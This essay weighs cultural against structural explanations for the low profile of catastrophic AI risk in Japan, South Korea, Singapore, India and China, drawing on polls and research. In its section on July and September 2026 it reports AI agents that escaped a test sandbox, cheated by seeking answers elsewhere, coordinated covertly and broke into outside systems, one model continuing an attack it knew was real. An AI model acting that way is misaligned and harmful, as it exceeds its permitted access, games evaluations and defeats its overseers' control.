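# Why Catastrophic AI Risk Has Had a Low Profile in Asian AI Safety Work: Cultural and Structural Explanations

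## What needs explaining

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or irreversible harm to society. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a capable model to design a pathogen, or through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Researchers in the United States and Britain have argued about both for well over a decade. In Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, people who work on AI safety have mostly focused instead on whether systems treat people fairly, protect their data, perform reliably and earn enough trust for firms to adopt them. Some writers attribute the difference to culture, and others to each country's position in the AI industry and in world politics. During 2026 some of these governments began to talk about loss of control as well, which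 makes it possible to test the two explanations against each other.

### Two vocabularies for AI safety

Published definitions of loss of control require that control be hard or impossible to regain, but they differ in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, require that there be "no clear path to regaining control" and include cases in which people give up control passively. An agent that evades its restrictions for a week before engineers switch it off meets neither definition.

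The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government organised in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. It uses both of the usual framings of AI safety. The responsible-AI framing describes safety in terms of fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and trusted use. Casper and Mindermann use it to explain why AI agents need better risk management: "uncertainty over their reliability, security, and trustworthiness has become a barrier to adoption". The harm in this case is that businesses delay using a useful product. The catastrophic-risk framing describes safety in terms of loss of control, mass-casualty misuse or human extinction. In their chapter on risk assessment, Casper and Mindermann report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

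Authors mix framings within a single paper, so a framing describes a passage better than it describes a country. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) recommends multilingual models, inclusive processes and rules that fit local conditions, which is almost entirely the language of responsible AI. But its summary also lists "catastrophic risk management" among the things the region should build up.

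### Six meanings of "low salience"

Salience is how prominent a risk is in what people say, study, fund and legislate. Someone who calls the salience of catastrophic AI risk low in Asia may have any of six things in mind:

- public worry: how many ordinary people say that AI frightens them, and what about it does;
- expert belief: how likely researchers and officials privately think a catastrophe is;
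- research output: how many papers and research groups deal with loss of control or mass-casualty misuse;
- official wording: the terms that appear in laws, strategies and speeches;
- institutions and budgets: whether a public body has the staff, money and mandate to test models for dangerous capabilities;
- diplomatic commitments: what a government has signed or proposed abroad.

Strictly speaking, expert belief is not salience, since a person can think a disaster is likely and never mention it. It is on the list because people often infer it from the other five items.

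Public worry has the most data behind it. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The figure for India was 19%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Such figures are the usual evidence that Asian publics are relaxed about AI, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. In a survey by the polling firm Ipsos (2026), 74% of South Koreans said that AI excited them, but 55% expected it to make the job market worse and only 14% expected an improvement. Japanese respondents reported little excitement and little nervousness, so a single scale from worried to hopeful doesn't describe their views well.

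None of those questions is about catastrophe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, reports that people worry mainly about job losses, privacy violations and loss of control, and less often about existential threats. Even in the United States, one survey cited in the review found that 34% of respondents thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophic outcome. General unease about AI is therefore a poor measure of concern about mass death, in Asia or elsewhere.

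Expert belief is harder to determine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts across the field disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be, so an expert in Tokyo who says little about it may still be concerned. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part as individuals, and their agreement on research priorities does not show how likely they think the risks are.

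A country can be low on one measure and high on another. South Korea had the lowest share of mainly concerned adults in Pew's survey, but it has an AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Casper and Mindermann list two people from that institute among their contributors, along with one from Japan's institute and one from India's IT ministry. In Singapore, 61% of Ipsos respondents were excited about AI, but in September 2026 its government joined 21 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration that calls for human control of frontier AI, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them.

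Any one of the measures can also mislead on its own. A safety institute may spend its whole budget checking chatbots for errors, and a minister may sign a declaration that no domestic agency has the means to act on. Official wording can understate concern, because officials sometimes describe grave worries in mild terms.

### Culture and position

The cultural explanation attributes the low profile of catastrophic risk to values, religion, stories and ideas about machines. People who grew up with friendly robots in comics, or with a religious tradition that draws no sharp line between living and non-living things, may find the idea of a machine turning on its makers less natural than people who grew up with *Frankenstein* do. Families and schools pass on these attitudes, which change over decades. If they are the main cause, concern should stay low or rise slowly, even in an alarming year,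 and it should change at roughly the same time in countries with similar traditions.

The structural explanation starts from a country's position in AI, meaning its labs, funding, economy and diplomacy. Where no frontier lab operates, few people see the most capable models before release or know anyone who does. Much of the early money for work on catastrophic AI risk came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, and little of it went to Asia. A government whose country is behind the leaders may also judge that slowing its own AI would lose it more than it would gain in safety (the catch-up logic). Most of these countries are middle powers, which have resources and diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. A country's position can change within months, when its government gains early access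 to a model, opens an institute or wins a seat in a negotiation. If position is the main cause, concern should rise sharply after such changes, and culturally similar neighbours should differ in their level of concern when their positions differ.

The contrast in speed is real but imperfect. National income and industrial strength also change slowly, and a film or a week of frightening headlines can alter public mood in days. So one has to identify what changed just before concern rose, not only show that it rose quickly.

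Much of the argument depends on separating why concern was low in 2024 from why it rose in certain places in the autumn of 2026. A good explanation of the first can be useless for the second. In India, the share of adults who were mainly concerned in 2025 was among the lowest that Pew found, yet between 2024 and 2025 nervousness about AI rose more there than in any other country in the data behind Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not conflict. By 2026, 63% of Indians told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, and 79% that it excited them.

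Something that stays constant cannot by itself explain a change. Defenders of the cultural explanation can fairly reply that culture may affect how strongly a country reacts to a shock, even if it does not determine when the shock happens. People may also have changed their views because they saw new evidence of danger. Both possibilities make it more useful to compare several countries that received the same news at the same time.

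### July and September 2026

The news came from American labs, and the first part concerned AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and part of OpenAI's own research network. A main driver was that agents cheated by looking elsewhere for answers to the test. Of the problems that came up on the message board, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and later called the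 incident a "warning shot".

McKinney and Haggard (2026), in *Why AI needs more time*, a guest column in the Korea Herald, wrote that about 700 agents took part in the break-in and called the episode a startling example of loss of human control. By the definitions above, that is too strong, and the episode is better described as a precursor, in which control failed for some weeks before people regained it. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring then caught suspicious activity on 19 July, staff began stopping the test runs, and the company quarantined the model most responsible.

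After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, another frontier lab, reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The earliest happened in April, so "the July incidents" refers to when the incidents became public. Unlike in OpenAI's case, the cause was a misconfiguration that left an internet connection open, although the test instructions stated that there was none. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a model pursue what its developers intend. That interpretation favours the company, but it also disclosed that one older model continued its attack after identifying the target as real in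 its written reasoning.

The second event came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Amodei feared a swarm of agents like July's could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay in separate statements within nine hours, with different degrees of commitment; Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe. That would be a capability-restricting rule, which limits how powerful an AI system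 may become or how fast companies may develop it, rather than how people use it. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

Readers in Asia had reasons to take the September call seriously and reasons to discount it. The people who made it knew the strongest models better than anyone, but they also led the market. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic, and Heck's list of requests included a block on sales of the most advanced chips to China. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that no one in China was having the same kind of moment. This was a journalist's judgement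 the day after the call, not a finding about Chinese opinion.

It matters for the comparison that the same news reached every country within days and that no nation's religion or folklore changed between June and October.

### Why these five countries

The pattern needs explaining in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. The comparison includes China because it shares cultural traditions with several of these countries but has a very different position in AI.

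| Country | Population | Income | Political system | AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 1.4 billion | Middle, near the high-income line | One-party state | Labs that are the main rivals of the US leaders |
| India | More than 1.4 billion | Lower-middle | Federal parliamentary democracy | Large software-services sector and user base, young model developers |
| Japan | About 120 million | High | Parliamentary democracy | Robotics, electronics and chip-making equipment, smaller domestic models |
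| South Korea | About 52 million | High | Presidential democracy | Memory chips, several domestic model developers |
| Singapore | About 6 million | High | Parliamentary republic, one party in government since 1959 | Testing, deployment and regional offices, no frontier lab |

Some comparisons between countries are especially useful for testing these explanations. Most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, so China and Singapore share much of their cultural inheritance, but China is a huge country with near-frontier labs, while Singapore is a city that buys most of its AI from abroad. Japan and South Korea are both rich US allies with AI safety institutes, so if concern grew much faster in one than in the other, a crude structural explanation would also be hard to defend. India is largely outside the Confucian traditions that writers often cite to explain East Asian attitudes, so those traditions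 cannot explain low concern there.

Five countries are a small sample, and they are not independent of one another. Their officials attend the same summits, read the same reports and copy policies that seem to work in neighbouring countries. Comparing them can provide strong evidence against an explanation but is much less able to prove one.

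## The cultural explanation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has warned since 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity. *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn’t*, an essay in Old North Whale Review, says these warnings have rarely started a serious conversation in China, where people talk about AI as a threat to jobs, a way to save time and a chance to make money. The essayist agrees with another writer, Zilan Qian, that the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught many Chinese people to skip resistance and go straight to acceptance. But that explains only how people deal with unemployment, and the essayist still wonders why AI "never triggers a deeper fear".

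The cultural explanation is that people in much of Asia inherited ideas that make machines less alarming. Its simplest form compares national outlooks. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, lists existential risk among the worries of Western nations and writes that people in Japan regard AI as "an extension of human labor, not a threat". A commentary in Asia Times contrasts the mostly Western signatories of a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with a Chinese discourse in which technology must serve the common good. Neither source is strong evidence. Frimpong could use only English-language literature, and a review of what other authors have written about Japan will repeat their clichés along with their findings.

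Psychologists have produced a version of the cultural explanation that is easier to test, because it describes how a tradition could affect a person's reaction to a machine. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) ask why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners do, and look for answers in religion, popular media and everyday contact with technology. They discuss care robots, chatbots and medical algorithms but not extinction, so using their work to explain the low profile of catastrophic AI risk requires a further step.

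### People, things and spirits

Yam and colleagues begin with animism, the belief that spirits or souls inhabit the natural world. Early societies in Asia and Europe may have held it, but their traditions diverged over the past 3,000 years. Shinto teaches that *kami*, or divinity, lives in seas, mountains and flowers, and over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Some Buddhist teachings hold that even mountains and rivers can attain buddhahood. Judaism and Christianity set human beings apart from the rest of nature. Medieval Christians ranked everything in the universe, from rocks through plants, animals, people and angels up to God. Many Westerners no longer include God in this ranking but still treat human beings as central.

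Two psychological steps connect these ideas to robots. First, people tend to favour members of their own group, and a sharp line between humans and everything else puts robots outside the group. Second, when a machine outperforms people who believe that humans are uniquely intelligent, it threatens their idea of what makes humans special as well as their jobs. People who never ranked humans at the top have less status to lose. Yam and colleagues think this is why religious robots have done better in Japan. A 400-year-old temple in Kyoto has a robot called Mindar that delivers Buddhist sermons. In 2017, a Protestant church in Germany introduced a robot that gave blessings, which attracted a lot of press but few imitators.

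Most people in Tokyo or Seoul do not spend much time thinking about spirits, but Yam and colleagues argue that a way of life can affect how people think long after it has gone. They cite research in China which found that people from rice-growing regions, where farmers depended more on one another, still think differently from people in wheat-growing regions. This makes it plausible that animism still affects how people think, but doesn't show that it does.

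The account also fits some countries much better than others. Shinto is a Japanese religion, South Korea has a large Christian minority, and most Indians are Hindus, whose traditions Yam and colleagues do not discuss. Nearly all their Asian examples come from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They mention a study in which Indian engineers reacted to robots much as Singaporean participants did, but they describe it as a rare study.

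Some writers also trace fears of extinction by AI to Western apocalyptic religion, which taught people to expect history to end in catastrophe.

### Control and connection

A second mechanism is how people think about themselves. Cultural psychologists distinguish an independent model of the self from an interdependent one. In the independent model, a person is separate from other people and the physical world, acts on internal goals, and treats the environment as a background to act upon. In the interdependent model, a person is tied to other people and to the surroundings, and adjusts to both. Since AI is part of the surroundings, a person with an independent model should want to control it, while one with an interdependent model should want to get along with it. *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, from the Spanish business school Esade, draws a stronger contrast,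 saying that individualistic cultures tend to regard AI as a threat to autonomy, while collectivist ones are likely to regard it as "an extension of the self".

This mechanism is the one most closely related to loss of control. If being a person partly means controlling one's environment, then a machine that escapes control is about the worst machine imaginable. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* that in European American settings, AI that blurs the line between people and machines evokes "terror and fear that these machines will control and dominate humans".

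Ge and colleagues tested the idea with two online surveys. In the first, 373 people looked at seven pictures of a person and an environment, with arrows of different sizes between them, and chose the one that showed the ideal relationship. Chinese respondents wanted the environment to have more influence on the person than European American and African American respondents did. Group membership accounted for 7% of the variation in answers.

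In the second survey, 348 respondents each read one of six scenarios about AI, such as an AI that manages a home, tracks endangered species or detects errors on an assembly line. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel a connection with it. They then chose the description that better fit their ideal AI from each of nine pairs, such as "AI has little autonomy" or "AI has autonomy". Ge and colleagues combined these choices into a score for AI's "capacities to influence". The last column of the table gives eta squared, the share of variation in the answers that group membership accounts for.

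| What respondents rated | European American (127) | African American (105) | Chinese (116) | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connecting with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| Preference for AI with capacities to influence (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

About 76% of Chinese respondents preferred an AI with autonomy, compared with 28% of European Americans. About 52% of Chinese respondents preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms, compared with 20% in each American group. The African American results also support the cultural explanation, because both American groups live in the country with the most advanced labs but differed clearly in how much they wanted to connect with AI. Living near the industry therefore does not by itself determine these attitudes.

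For catastrophic risk, however, the first row is the most relevant, and it has the smallest difference. Chinese respondents rated control about half a point lower than European Americans did, but their average was still well above the middle of the scale, which Ge and colleagues say reflects a desire to have control over AI. The large differences concern warmth, emotion and sociability. A person may want a home assistant to be spontaneous and still want people to be able to switch it off.

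The survey has other limits. The Chinese sample was younger than the American ones and about 70% male. Ge and colleagues found that the national differences held after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they note that unmeasured differences between the samples could still explain the results. The measures were new, and the researchers do not know whether stated preferences predict how people behave with real systems. They also try to avoid treating a nation as having one fixed character, and point out that some regions of China are more independent in outlook than others.

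### Friendly machines

Stories are the third mechanism, and the one people outside universities mention most. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, an android who fights evil and saves lives, and Doraemon, a robotic cat who lives with a family and helps its young son out of trouble. Americans have *The Terminator*, in which machines set off a nuclear war and send a cyborg to kill a woman. Ge and colleagues open with a less familiar example, the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), which an American critic called "dreary". In the film, a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster.

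Yam and colleagues explain how films could affect attitudes to real technology. Few people have met a humanoid robot, so when asked about robots, they draw on the images they have seen. Repeated exposure to the same kind of image shifts what they consider normal. Frightening images also have more effect than pleasant ones, so a country whose films show both friendly and murderous robots will probably end up more anxious than one whose films show mostly friendly robots. This explanation extends easily to loss of control. When a scientist warns that AI may escape human control, an American listener already has a picture of what that means, and a Japanese listener may have a rather different one.

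A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies a similar argument to governments. It argues that Western reliance on "risk narratives" leads officials to treat AI as a safety issue, so they put review before scaling and give authority to specialist safety regulators. Chinese officials, it argues, treat AI more as a matter of mobilising resources. The cultural explanation can account for laws and budgets only if stories affect institutions as well as public mood, as this argument suggests.

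But the stories may be partly a result of policy. Yam and colleagues report that Japan's government has long promoted social robots (robots designed to interact with people) because the population is ageing and shrinking, and that the mass media have supported this effort. Some of what looks like culture would then have a structural cause, the shortage of workers. The usual examples are also selective. American children have friendly robots such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, and the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* centres on a rogue program.

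### Tests with robots, chatbots and cameras

The evidence for the general claim from studies of robots is mixed. Yam and colleagues cite one study in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, and another in which Spanish parents were more negative about robot teachers than parents in Korea and Japan were. But they also cite a comparison of Japanese and American participants in which both groups preferred humans to robots and associated weapons more with robots than with humans. This association was only slightly stronger among the Americans.

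Another study they cite compared Japanese and European participants. The Japanese had seen more robots on television and in comics but had less personal contact with them, so the study was a fairly direct test of whether friendly stories produce friendly attitudes. Both groups reported about the same level of fear. Other research on Japan is hard to interpret. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* points out that most studies of Japanese samples found negative attitudes only on particular parts of a standard questionnaire about robots, and that those parts differed between studies. Yam and colleagues conclude that there may be no easy answer to whether Eastern cultures accept machines more than Western ones do, and that most of the mechanisms they propose remain untested.

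Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine then tested two of those mechanisms on companion chatbots, in research summarised in PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. They surveyed 675 students in Canada, of East Asian or European descent, and 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Participants said how much they would enjoy talking to a chatbot, a stranger and a friend. Everyone preferred the friend, but Chinese adults expected to enjoy the chatbot more than the stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Chinese and Japanese adults were also more inclined to attribute human qualities to technology, which accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment. Familiarity with advanced technology did not fully account for the difference.

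That is the best support so far for the first mechanism, though two details fit it poorly. Among the students in Canada, those of East Asian and European descent did not differ in animism, the belief that is supposed to start the process, although the Chinese and Japanese adults in the second survey did score higher on it than the Americans. And when participants read about someone else forming a bond with a chatbot, the Japanese rated it lower than a bond between two people by about as much as the Americans did. Only the Chinese were clearly more approving. The religious argument should apply best to Japan, but Japan was closer to the United States on this measure than China was.

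A larger comparison of chatbot users gave an uncertain result. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that almost 68% of users found a chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike. Users in countries culturally further from the United States anthropomorphised it more, with a correlation of 0.52. But the figures imply that the calculation included only about ten countries, and with so few, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight.

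Traffic cameras are a useful check because people don't see them as potential companions. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance: cameras that human operators watch, cameras with AI analysis, and AI cameras that also display offenders' faces and names on a public screen. Chinese respondents accepted both AI versions more than Europeans and Americans did. But respondents in all three regions liked the human-operated version best and public shaming least. The answers may also reflect attitudes to the police more than attitudes to AI, since a person can accept an AI camera because they trust the authorities and still fear a machine that nobody controls.

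### What the polls measure

Most people who make the cultural argument rely on a poll. The best-known figures are the shares of people who say that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, 83% in China and 39% in the United States. Old North Whale Review attributes them to the 2026 edition of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI had published the same two figures a year earlier, along with 80% for Indonesia, 77% for Thailand, 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Ipsos, which collects the data, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On average, 59% thought that AI products did more good than harm, up from 55% in 2024. Those interviews took place more than a year before the incidents of July 2026, so they can only show what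 people thought beforehand.

The gap between China and the United States is large and has appeared in more than one year, so any explanation of Asian attitudes has to account for it. But the proposed cultural mechanisms don't predict the ranking of countries very well. Indonesia is among the most optimistic countries even though the theory's premises don't apply there, since most Indonesians are Muslims and Islam separates the creator from the creation about as sharply as Christianity does. The premises apply best in Japan, which has Shinto, Astro Boy and robot priests, but Ipsos found little excitement about AI there. The theory is therefore probably missing the main cause.

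Income may explain more of the pattern. In a survey of employees in 47 countries that Stanford HAI also reports, more than 80% of respondents in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work. These countries share little religion or folklore, but the survey's analysts class them all as emerging economies. Employees in Japan and South Korea were among the least likely to say that their organisations helped them learn about AI. Another possible cause is ambition. The title of openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* gives an interpretation of Chinese opinion that doesn't assume any special attitude to machines.

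Trust in government also varies widely between countries. In Singapore, 81% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States and 54% on average. People who expect the authorities to deal with AI's drawbacks have good reason to expect benefits, whatever they believe about spirits or selves. Trust in authority may itself be cultural, but it also depends on how well a government has performed, and including it in the cultural explanation makes that explanation harder to test.

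Another poll, however, found Southeast Asians less optimistic about AI than people worldwide. The 2024 World Risk Poll, which the Lloyd's Register Foundation runs as part of the Gallup World Poll, asked respondents in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 42% of men and 35% of women expected it mostly to help, compared with 36% and 30% in Southeast Asia. Roupakia (2024), who reports the Southeast Asian figures in *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia*, describes the region's outlook as cautious or uncertain.

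Differences in samples and questions could explain why the same region is among the most optimistic in one poll and below average in the other. Ipsos interviews people online, and Stanford HAI warns, about the survey of employees, that online samples in emerging economies contain too many young, urban and educated people. The World Risk Poll also covers countries that Ipsos leaves out. Someone who likes a translation app can easily answer a question about products and services, but may have no idea what AI will do to people by the 2040s. Low optimism in the World Risk Poll does not necessarily mean fear, since some respondents who were not optimistic may have had no opinion.

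Neither poll measures what people believe about catastrophe. The Ipsos question is about AI products and services, which most people will take to mean things they can use now, whereas most warnings about loss of control concern systems more capable than today's. Respondents also have to weigh benefits against drawbacks overall, and a small chance of an enormous disaster hardly affects that judgment. Suppose a woman in Bangkok uses AI every day, expects it to improve her life, and thinks there is a 5% chance that some future system will kill millions of people. She can honestly agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos would count her as an optimist, although many safety researchers would call that risk intolerable.

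Evidence from the United States shows that a group can be optimistic about AI and also worry about catastrophe. In surveys by Pew Research Center, 84% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Yet AI researchers, including Hinton, have issued many of the best-known warnings about catastrophe.

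Opinion researchers rarely ask about the kind of AI that warnings of catastrophe describe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviews 251 studies, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, is almost absent from them. In at least one survey, researchers did ask students at elite Chinese universities directly about extreme risks. But for most of Asia, the link between liking AI and not fearing a catastrophe is an assumption.

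### What the explanation predicts

The cultural explanation could still be right about why concern started low, even if the usual polls are poor evidence for it. It predicts that concern changes slowly and at a similar pace in similar countries, which implies more specific predictions about a shock such as the one of July 2026.

The survey of students in Canada gives a rough idea of how quickly cultural attitudes change. Students of East Asian descent born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere. Growing up in another country seems to shift such attitudes only modestly. A few months of alarming news should therefore raise worry briefly but leave research agendas and laws mostly unchanged. Lasting change should begin with younger people who grew up with different stories.

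If the cultural explanation is right, China and Singapore should stay fairly close together. Japan should be among the slowest to change, because the religious argument and the argument from friendly stories are both strongest there. India is harder to place because the theory barely covers it.

Culture could also affect which dangers people worry about. People who see AI mainly as something to relate to would probably think first of the dangers of relationships, such as lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots or children trusting them too much. A government acting on these worries would write rules about companionship apps but have little reason to test whether a model can evade its operators. No one cited above makes this prediction, but it follows from Ge and colleagues' findings about connection.

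If the cultural explanation is right, funding and access to frontier models should do little to increase attention to catastrophic risk. A grant programme can pay people to study loss of control, and an agreement with a frontier lab can let officials test a model before its release, but neither changes the ideas about machines that those people grew up with. Researchers in Seoul or Tokyo would take the money and keep working mostly on reliability and fairness, and officials who saw a dangerous test result would tend to treat it as a product defect.

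## Distance from the leading AI labs

Another view is that officials in Tokyo would worry about a dangerous test result as much as officials in London would, but that few officials in Asia have been in a position to see one. On this view, people worry about catastrophe where companies build frontier models because they see the evidence early, know others who take it seriously, and often have jobs that require them to think about it. Most of these companies are in California. A researcher in Osaka or Hyderabad usually encounters the same models later, as finished products with safeguards added.

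"Distance" here refers more to a lack of contact and access than to geography. Some of the best evidence for the argument is about academics who work within an hour's drive of the labs.

### How proximity could produce concern

Staff at a frontier lab use a model before anyone else does, and they remember what earlier models couldn't do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One who had left a frontier lab said that people inside could recall the objections others had raised to rapid progress, and that "they just turned out to be false". Outsiders see only what the labs release, and they may see less in future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to use models that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected labs to release them publicly.

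Concern about catastrophic AI risk also spreads through contact with lab staff. The participants at frontier companies all reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and one said that the company's leaders raised their worries unprompted. A participant from academia said that anyone who brought up such ideas there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab employees can also spread their worries through a city because they have friends, former colleagues and acquaintances in journalism and politics, but few of these employees live in Seoul or Delhi.

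Testing a model gives outsiders their own evidence about it. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in 2026, Anthropic had several groups spend thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names only one foreign government body among them, Britain's AI Security Institute. British officials could therefore see for themselves what the model did, while most other governments had to rely on published summaries. Testing can also give a country influence. 김 (2026) argues in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, a ZDNet Korea report, that a country needs to be able to check new models' risks directly to bring technical evidence to negotiations over standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a joint body to set such standards.

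It is hard to study loss of control full-time without an employer who wants the work done. Some of Field and colleagues' participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. If those labs are abroad, a country may lose the researchers who would have warned about the risk at home. A branch office only partly solves this problem. Anthropic has opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the South Korean government, which brings Koreans into contact with lab staff. But if the office mainly sells and supports products, it will create few jobs in safety research.

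Finally, a government with a frontier lab on its territory has to decide how to oversee it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by sending a letter. An Asian government can restrict how people use an American model within its borders, but it can't give orders to the model's developers. If no domestic company would be subject to a rule restricting AI capabilities, a ministry has little reason to draft one or to hire staff who understand the dangers it would address.

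### Domestic labs and foreign models

A country can become less distant from the frontier in two ways, and the argument predicts different things for each.

In the first version, the country's own labs approach the frontier. All five channels then begin to operate within the country. Local engineers see surprising behaviour, talk about it, hire people to study it and attract regulators' attention. In the second version, foreign frontier models begin to affect the country. Suppose a Singaporean bank learns that an American model can break into its payment system. The bank's managers may never have met anyone who built the model, but they now have a practical reason to care what it can do.

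Unlike the first version, the second can explain concern in a country with no frontier lab. But it is also easier to fit to any case after the fact, because by 2026 frontier models affected almost every country in some way. It is useful only if researchers specify in advance which effects count, such as a serious attack, a credible warning of one, or an agreement that lets officials test a model.

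### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems develop increasingly better AI systems until people are no longer needed in the process. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other firms or non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

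Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants disagreed mainly over how clear the path to it was. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought that gradual improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem. Stanford is in Silicon Valley, so geography can't account for that difference, but contact with the leading labs and access to them might.

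Field and colleagues also report the views of researchers in other countries. A professor from China said that when he discussed an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people didn't think it was possible. He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. Several views from Europe, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, were similarly sceptical, and a doctoral student contrasted them with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

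Distance from the leading labs explains this pattern better than a division between East and West. If concern came mainly from Christian ideas about human uniqueness or films such as *The Terminator*, the views of Germans and Britons should be closer to those of Californians than to those of Chinese researchers. Instead, Chinese and European researchers are on the sceptical side along with many American academics, and most of them don't work at a frontier lab.

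The evidence is thin, however, and Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative. They found ten of the participants through professional networks and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so people with strong views on the subject were more likely to be included. Only one researcher developed the categories for analysing the transcripts. One professor's account of reactions on social media is weak evidence about Chinese researchers, and a few Europeans are not enough to establish what Europeans think. Someone may also doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still fear that AI will help a terrorist make a pathogen.

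Even a much larger study with the same result would not show why lab staff are more concerned. They may have better evidence, or people who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to join a lab. Sceptical participants suggested another reason, that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do. Silicon Valley also has its own culture, with shared stories about the future and social rewards for taking them seriously. The interviews are therefore evidence against a simple contrast between Asia and the West, but they don't rule out every cultural explanation.

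### Concern far from the labs

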